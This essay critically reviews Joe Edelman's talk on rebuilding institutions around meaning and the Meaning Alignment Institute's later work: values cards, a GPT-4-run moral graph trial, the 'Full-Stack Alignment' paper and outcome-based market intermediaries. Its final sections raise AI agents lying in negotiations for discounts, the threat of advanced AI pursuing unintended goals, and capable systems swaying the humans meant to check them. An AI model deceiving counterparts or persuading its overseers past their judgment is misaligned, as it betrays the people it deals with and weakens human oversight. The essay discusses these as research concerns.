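The database would be unusually intimate, because it would record what each person is missing. In the talk's example, Apple uses the answers, and Edelman expects that software will later find evidence of people's values in their messages. In online notes on the talk, also titled *Rebuilding Society on Meaning*, a reader worries that an advertising business would use this research to justify more surveillance and manipulation. When Wright suggested that a dictatorship might misuse knowledge of people's values, Edelman agreed that the danger was real and said he hoped to spread pluralism along with the technology.

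That is a hope rather than a safeguard. In the same interview, he made the more practical suggestion that a recommender should show users what it has guessed about them and let them correct it. Users would then control what their profile contains, but not who else reads it.

### From a breakdance circle to TikTok

Even this app store would leave each developer facing a crowd of strangers. For an alternative, Edelman starts with a breakdance circle, where dancers take turns in the middle while the rest cheer. They broadly agree on what makes dancing good, such as technical skill and a personal style. They know each other's names, and they all try to bring out the best in whoever is dancing. A circle is more open to strangers than a group of friends dancing at home, and better at bringing out talent.

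He thinks science works similarly on a larger scale. A paper starts with a group of collaborators, then goes to advisers who check its methods. Next it goes to reviewers, who may check whether it engages with the field, and finally to audiences at conferences and lab meetings. Each group can send comments back and pass the best work forward, adding labels such as "grounded claims". The system grows by adding more groups of the same kind, groups that handle more polished work, and new chains of groups for new fields.

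Edelman calls this structure a space train. He told Rutt that he used to call it a "legitimation process", a term from sociology. He gave sports and Quaker meetings as other rough examples, since a local group can send someone on to a regional one. Sandra, who had to dumb down her games for strangers, would develop them with other event designers. Her colleagues would tag an evening with a benefit they attest to, such as opening up creativity. Through that tag, the evening would reach curators and then groups of friends who attend together, so Sandra could drop the introduction rounds.

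In the redesigned TikTok, users swipe up and down to change videos, and left and right to change groups. Members of one group, "Solace and Wisdom", make video replies to people who are having a hard time. John Green shares a draft with the group in which he talks to a crying woman about an Emily Dickinson poem. The other members can suggest improvements or add tags for the kinds of excellence the group looks for. The tags make the video appear in other groups, where the woman might see it.

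Edelman had described part of this idea to Wright. He had perhaps 4,000 friends and followers on Facebook, and not knowing which of them would see a post gave him a kind of stage fright. He expected future networks to let people post to a small circle first, revise, and then share the post more widely.

This is the most promising of the four designs, because sharing drafts gives people a reason to talk before they perform for a crowd. But reviewing the drafts would take a lot of work. If each draft needs three opinions, a group has to give three for every video it posts, and people who open TikTok to rest may not bother. A newcomer's draft might be ignored, even though Green's would get plenty of attention.

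Groups can also share bad values. People who enjoy humiliating their former partners could swap drafts, tag the cruellest and pass them on, and they would have a working space train. Edelman might answer that cruelty isn't really a source of meaning for them. He told Wright that in hundreds of interviews, people's values had turned out to be mostly good, though he admitted he didn't have much data. But an interviewer can question what people say they value, and the TikTok design includes no way to do that.

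### Credit, payment and the example of science

Edelman offers three reasons why space trains are not already the norm. Groups have to agree on what they value, which is hard without a shared vocabulary, and he hopes values cards and language models will help. Space trains are made of spaces, which have also been hard to make. Finally, nobody has worked out how to assign credit and payment when several groups produce something together. He gave Rutt a fourth reason, that a button for joining a suitable subgroup takes more effort than "subscribe", so a platform that used it would gain subscribers more slowly.

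Payment is simple when a professional serves a pile of strangers, because it can be based on what the customers gain. Suppose instead that a writer, an adviser and a curator together make something worth €90 to its audience, which would be worth nothing if any one of them were missing. The full €90 depends on each of them, but paying each of them €90 would cost €270. Economists have rules for such cases. One is the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the three could have joined. Here it gives them €30 each.

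To calculate it, however, you have to know what every possible combination of people would have produced. Edelman hopes to use the data that software collects on participation. Those records would show that somebody commented on a draft, but not how bad the draft would have been without the comment. He relates the difficulty to the economics of public goods and calls it an open question, though he is optimistic.

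Edelman's account of science suggests that he should worry about this more. Science is his best example of a space train, but he also says it has decayed into a funnel for citations. He blames "publish or perish", which favours safe, incremental papers, and competition for university posts, which favours flashy ones. Science still has its research groups, reviewers and conferences, so if he is right about the decay, a space train can keep its structure and lose the deep work it was supposed to protect.

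Citations also closely resemble Edelman's tags, since scientists attach them to work they have found worth using. Citations became a target because universities and funders needed a quick way to decide whom to reward. TikTok's tags would become a target too once they determined who got paid. Breakdance circles may avoid this problem mainly because so little money depends on them.

The draft lecture finds another fault in scientific publishing. A scientist who values intellectual humility may need to admit that she was hasty, but she can't publish that admission on its own, and she can't learn from published papers which peers would respond kindly. In the talk, Edelman proposes a public list of open questions and a "method slam", where scientists compete to suggest ways of answering each other's questions. He also suggests awarding prizes or positions for good questions and methods. One group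 of collaborators could try most of this cheaply. The prizes would give scientists something new to chase, though good questions may be a better target than citations.

Edelman wants to repair democracy and education in the same way, but he doesn't work out a design for either. He told Rutt that people find meaning in deliberation that produces ideas no elite would have had, and in being able to lead whatever their background. In the draft lecture, he praises jury service, where an oath, a closed room and several rounds of discussion help citizens put their own goals aside. But a jury has only twelve members, and he doesn't say how millions of people would choose a government, or how a school would decide who passes.

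### What happened to the students and their projects

Edelman began teaching the method in 2017. The School for Social Design's *Practices and Methods* describes a first month of interviewing people about their values, followed by six weeks of sketching and prototyping. Students from Facebook, Google, Mozilla and many startups brought their hardest design problems. The results were mixed for about four years, and Edelman apologises for them in the talk. This was because the methods were clunky at first, and the teaching was still only so-so after they improved.

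In the talk, Edelman briefly describes seeing Cathrine, Nick, Dara and Greg redesign their products around kinds of socialising they found meaningful, and Wiley and his wife change cities and jobs. The school also says that a student called Will redesigned a loan app to make its users feel financially empowered instead of just finding them cheap loans, but it doesn't report how the borrowers fared. These success stories come from people who were selling the course, and they leave out the many students it didn't help.

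Edelman's most impressive figures come from Couchsurfing. He told Wright that about 70% of experiences were positive when he arrived and 94% when he left, with large falls in theft and other crime. He credits repeated changes whose effects the company could observe, sometimes by giving a change to only half the users. That is a good argument for experiments, but he did this work years before he had the method he now teaches.

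No one appears to have independently evaluated the school or its method. A first test need not be expensive. Someone could run two similar retreats, design only one with the method, and ask the participants a year later what they were working on.

The talk names six people who were using the method or had used it, on projects ranging from dating events to a financial planning app, but gives no results. One of them, Ryan Mather, made a day planner, but there seems to be no public record of how well it worked.

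Jason Benn's project is easier to trace. He was building "the Neighborhood", a community of group houses in San Francisco, which by 2024 had grown into a nonprofit called City Campus. The Real Deal's *Nonprofit City Campus unveils co-living project for SF neighborhoods* (2024) reports that the group wanted to turn a square mile of the city into a co-living campus, funded by donations and a real estate agency. In *Launching City Campus*, Benn says that The Commons, one part of the project, started with about $150,000 and had become profitable.

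So people will pay for this kind of space, but that may not be due to Edelman's method, because Benn had already co-founded a shared house in 2017. As an example of the community's "good vibes", Benn also says he bumps into friends once every 40 minutes. In the talk, Edelman warns bar owners about this kind of number.

SFist's *Tech folk propose multigenerational urban campus* (2024) criticised the plan as gentrification, compared it to a gated community and asked who would have to leave to make room for it. Edelman's method would not have prompted Benn to ask that, because a designer who lists hard steps and crowding out is thinking about the people inside the space, not the neighbours who might lose their homes.

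## From the talk to full-stack alignment

At the end of *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning*, Edelman grants that it may seem implausible for a handful of ideas to solve so many social problems, and he responds with a theory of history.

Edelman says societies can organise only around what people can tell each other about themselves, so they reorganise when people acquire a new vocabulary. Medieval society organised around roles, such as king, peasant or priest. Then people learned to talk about goals, which let them make contracts, form temporary coalitions and vote. A later vocabulary of consumer tastes and subcultures led to new institutions. Edelman thinks these vocabularies are becoming less useful. Vocabularies of feelings and oppression could replace them, but neither shows people how to rebuild a large institution,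 so he proposes a vocabulary of meaning.

He offers no evidence that the words came first, and the causation could run the other way. Medieval merchants made contracts too, and people who trade for a living have good reason to learn to state their goals clearly. The theory also fits poorly with the story of Margaret's restaurant, where society reorganised so that good cooking could reach more people, without anyone needing a new vocabulary. In a later interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman credits the theory to Charles Taylor and perhaps the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. He also adds a feedback loop, in which people whom institutions treat as having values come to see themselves that way and then demand more such institutions. This version is more plausible, but it gives less reason to start with the vocabulary.

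### A movement becomes an institute

The talk's plan began with prototypes and a community. One prototype was to be an event, a little like a church service, where everyone's sources of meaning would float on the walls. Next, a million people would get profiles of what they find meaningful. Thousands of designers, new recommenders and a marketplace would serve them, and eventually they would form a political movement. Edelman worried that other people would co-opt it, as he thinks oil companies used environmentalism to shut down nuclear power. He admitted he had no concrete plan to prevent this.

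The work that followed was smaller and more academic. In its newsletter on 29 August 2023, the organisation now called the Meaning Alignment Institute announced a new name and proposed using people's values to train language models. By October it had run a trial with 500 Americans, with OpenAI's support. The interviewing software, which the talk had covered in a few sentences, had become the main project.

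Edelman told The Jim Rutt Show that a research network had since grown around the work, mostly at universities but with some members at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He compared his role to a gardener's. He still believes in the theory of history, but now looks for places where someone would gain by adopting one of the ideas early. Starting there seems better, because a research group can test whether values cards work before anyone asks a million people to organise their lives around them.

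### The first moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the first large trial of values cards. Their method, moral graph elicitation, is meant to turn many people's values into guidance for a language model.

The participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made, or about a person they admired, until it could write a values card, which the participant could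 edit. The process produced a card for 97% of participants and took a median of 15 minutes.

The cards alone don't determine which value a chatbot should follow. GPT-4 therefore wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Value A counts as wiser than value B in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with something else. Each participant judged three stories, and the researchers drew an arrow between two values wherever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

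To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D gains some of A's support even though nobody compared D with B. This resembles filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, and then following the referrals.

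In the abortion scenario, the researchers looked at 60 conversations in which a woman said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As more arrows came in, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can surface expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. It is a nice result, but it concerns only one card in one scenario.

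Most participants said they felt well represented by the process (89.1%) and that their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph (89%). Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. There was no correlation between how ideological someone's first message was and how well they thought their values expressed what they cared about.

The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers admit they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing some participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. In another result, participants endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers read this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. It could equally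 mean that the cards sound agreeable anywhere, which would be a problem for a method whose main claimed advantage is sensitivity to context.

The trial also did not test the talk's hardest problems. Participants said what a chatbot should attend to when advising a stranger, but a bar owner or an app store would need people to say what is missing from their own lives. No company's income depended on the answers, either. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer such a model.

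### The full-stack paper

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the project from chatbots to institutions. The institute released a first version in July 2025 and the current one that December. The paper has 32 authors, eight of them core contributors, so not every claim in it is necessarily Edelman's. Tan Zhi-Xuan, for example, works on how machines can learn social norms, a subject Edelman barely mentions in the talk.

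The paper starts from the observation that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with everyone else's. It therefore proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, which it calls full-stack alignment. The "stack" is the series of layers that information about people passes through. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

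They give three reasons why this persists. Incentives at one layer distort values at another. Shared goals become hard to express, as when debates about schools focus only on test scores. And technology changes much faster than regulation, which takes years to respond.

They also blame the two usual ways of representing what people want. One is the preference model, which underlies markets, voting and the training of chatbots on people's rankings of answers. A ranking doesn't show whether a choice came from ambition or social pressure, and it doesn't include reasons, so a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste. Some economists try to correct preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or without full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that preferences can't settle this.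 They are right, but the same argument applies to values cards, because somebody has to decide which interview answers count as values.

The alternative is to write values as plain text. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Helping could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts, and the instruction doesn't settle which. If the company adds "but be safe", the chatbot may start refusing all medical questions.

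Values cards are also text that a language model has to interpret. Edelman told The Jim Rutt Show that he has nothing against text and wants a theory of how much you must write down to convey a value. Values cards therefore differ from other written guidance in degree. His example of vague guidance was the constitution Anthropic used to train its Claude models, which left words like "helpful" undefined. That example is out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the constitution with one that explains the reasons for its principles (*Claude's new constitution*, January 2026). The Meaning Alignment Institute published its thoughts on the new constitution in February 2026.

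What the paper proposes instead are thick models of value, structured representations that constrain what can count as a value or norm without dictating which ones people should hold. It compares them to a grammar, which limits how you can build a sentence but leaves you free to choose what to say. A good model would meet three requirements:

- It would separate values and norms from fads, addictions and outside pressure, and a considered change of mind from manipulation.
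- It would represent what groups share, including social roles and public goods such as trust.
- It would preserve the reasons behind values, so that people and machines can apply them to new situations.

Edelman's attentional policies are one candidate. Another is Tan's model of norms, in which a machine watches how people behave, infers their goals, and looks for patterns in when they set those goals aside. Edelman gives the example of a robot in a German sauna, which might work out the customs this way. A third is contractualist reasoning, which means working out what rules the people affected would agree to. An AI moderator that reasoned like this might see why a ban on slurs shouldn't apply to members of a minority who are reclaiming one.

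Edelman and colleagues see five uses for such models:

- A personal assistant could find out whether a user who asks about health wants a longer life or more joy in moving around.
- AI agents that take over human jobs could recognise the norms of those jobs and adapt to them.
- AI negotiators could look for agreements that each party can justify to the others.
- Markets could pay companies for the good they do their customers.
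- AI representatives could respond to fast-moving corporate plans on behalf of citizens, using a record of what those citizens value.

### What changed between the two texts

| | The 2023 talk | The 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Why institutions fail people | They pile up strangers, and people lack words for meaning | Layers lose information, shared goals go unspoken, regulation is slow |
| What institutions should register | Sources of meaning | Values and norms |
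| How to pay for benefit | Perhaps through insurance | Market intermediaries |
| Alternative to piles of strangers | Space trains | None in the main text |
| Role of AI | Interviewing people and recommending things to them | The main subject, and much of the solution |
| Route to change | A mass movement | A research programme |

Both texts include Sen's critique of preferences and the idea that values show up in what people attend to. The paper's biggest improvement on the talk is its treatment of norms. In the talk, social expectations mostly crowd out what people find meaningful. But a breakdance circle depends on people taking turns, and science depends on people reporting their results honestly, so a theory of good institutions has to account for norms that help.

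Dropping space trains is a bigger loss than it may look, because they were Edelman's answer to the problem he considered most fundamental. The designs that replaced them mostly serve large numbers of individuals who never meet. The proposal for democracy is even further from the talk. Edelman complained that democracies had stopped being places of debate. AI representatives that act too fast for citizens to follow would leave people with even less to debate, and the paper lists their legitimacy as an open question.

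As a remedy for the lossy stack, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes companies watching "hybrid metrics" that combine engagement with users' satisfaction and wellbeing. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" was an earlier metric of roughly this kind.

### Paying for benefit

Market intermediaries are the paper's most developed institutional proposal. In *Market Intermediaries*, a June 2025 post from the Meaning Alignment Institute, Klingefjord and Edelman argue that companies charge by the hour or the month because those things are easy to measure. One customer paying $20 has no power to demand a different contract. An intermediary would interview thousands of customers about the outcomes they want, group those with similar needs, and offer the supplier a single large contract whose price depends on the results.

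Edelman's example is 10,000 people who use a chatbot for learning. Suppose each would normally pay $20 a month. The supplier proposes a minimum and a maximum payment, and the share of users who learn what they hoped to determines where the payment falls between them. A confident supplier would propose a wider range. The figures are invented.

| Users who reach their learning goal | Cautious supplier ($16 to $24 each) | Confident supplier ($10 to $30 each) |
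|---|---|---|
| 30% | $184,000 | $160,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 80% | $224,000 | $260,000 |

The intermediary would also arrange financing so that suppliers don't have to wait months for their money. Some airlines already pay for engine maintenance according to whether the aircraft can fly, and some health insurers pay providers according to how healthy their patients are.

However, it is easy to verify that an aircraft can fly. A reader of the post pointed out that a gym can't make its members train properly, so pay based on their health would depend heavily on things the gym doesn't control. Suppliers could also improve their results by choosing their customers. A tutor with a wide payment range would prefer eager students, much as the bars in the talk preferred smiling friends. Klingefjord and Edelman recognise that shops might bribe customers for good reviews, and want audited,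 competing non-profits to run the assessments. Audits can catch bribes, but it's much harder to catch a supplier that quietly discourages difficult people from signing up.

The institute planned to test this on social life. Meaning Alignment Institute's *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, a funding page, describes small groups of 12 to 20 people followed by a test with 200, who would share $20,000. A language model would find out what was missing from their lives and spend the money accordingly. Under another proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, event organisers would be paid only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience, and a control group would spend its own money as usual. The control group is a strength, but the payment rule would recreate the problem of the free drink in the bar example, because every organiser would want a good report.

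It is unclear whether the 200-person test took place. The June 2025 post said it would happen that summer, and the later proposal said autumn. The funding page says the project is funded and "well underway", and that early results will follow. In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to try an app that suggests activities to pairs of friends, and said the contracts would come only once the app worked well. The institute's newsletter had reported no results by December 2025, and none seem to have appeared since.

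Austin Chen, who helped fund the project, said he would have been more excited by a tool that 200 people were willing to pay for than by a research paper. People continuing to pay for a service is better evidence of its value than people saying they enjoyed a free evening. But their payments would be revealed preferences, the kind of evidence the institute wants to move away from.

### Does defining values impose them?

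Rutt asked Edelman how he could define what counts as a value without building in his own. Edelman proposed two tests for a model. It should be able to express values and norms that people already recognise, such as different styles of honesty, and unable to express things that are neither, such as "purple flamingos".

This is a sensible test, but flamingos are too easy a case. The hard cases are deeply held convictions that the model excludes. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, and their interviewer steers people away from such statements towards personal choices. By that definition, "abolish slavery" was an ideological statement. An interviewer might have helped an abolitionist write a card about noticing each person's dignity, but the card would have left out the demand to end slavery. The full-stack paper's approach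 can do better, because it could represent a ban on owning people as a norm. The paper also uses the rejection of slavery as an example of moral progress that preference models can't recognise.

Someone who opposes abortion because God forbids it may have a similar complaint. In the trial, such people tended to end up with cards about consulting wise mentors or a personal relationship with faith. They agreed that the cards expressed something they cared about, but that doesn't show they would accept the cards as a substitute for what they said first.

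### Does it help with AI alignment?

Rutt also told listeners that the paper was about something quite different from what Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky call AI alignment. They fear that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone. A better description of human values wouldn't stop a system that has learned to pursue something else. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their work differs somewhat from most alignment research and place it closest to "outer alignment", the problem of choosing the right objective rather than making sure a system adopts it.

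They argue that it is still relevant to the larger danger because values tied to particular contexts are less likely to be pushed to extremes, and because a superintelligent system could add arrows to a moral graph for humans to check. For the second point, they note that participants could assess GPT-4's stories. But if those participants were partly responding to good storytelling, a more capable system would be more persuasive and human checks would be less reliable.

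The full-stack paper has a better defence: even if engineers solved the technical alignment problem, AI that obeyed a harmful institution would still be a problem. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, part of a survey of AI safety research, includes the institute's work and estimates that the wider agenda has the equivalent of five full-time researchers. It also attributes to the agenda the bolder claim that many classic alignment problems come from a "type error about human values". The moral graph trial doesn't test that claim.

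Rutt's most persistent objection was that agents would cheat. If a landlord's AI agent gives discounts to tenants who share his values, the tenants' agents will lie. Edelman replied that many people already work on verifying what agents say, so he concentrates on finding deals that benefit both sides. That is a reasonable division of research, but the discount makes lying profitable, so his designs create some of the cheating that he leaves others to detect. He also acknowledged that an intermediary acting for tens of thousands of people could become dangerously powerful, and said the institute has seven to ten ideas for preventing this but doesn't know whether they will work.

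The paper's table comparing the three approaches openly describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Its comparison of outcomes is less fair. It illustrates preference models with a harm that has already happened, users trapped in endless scrolling, but illustrates thick models with a system nobody has built, in which democratic agents negotiate over infrastructure in real time.
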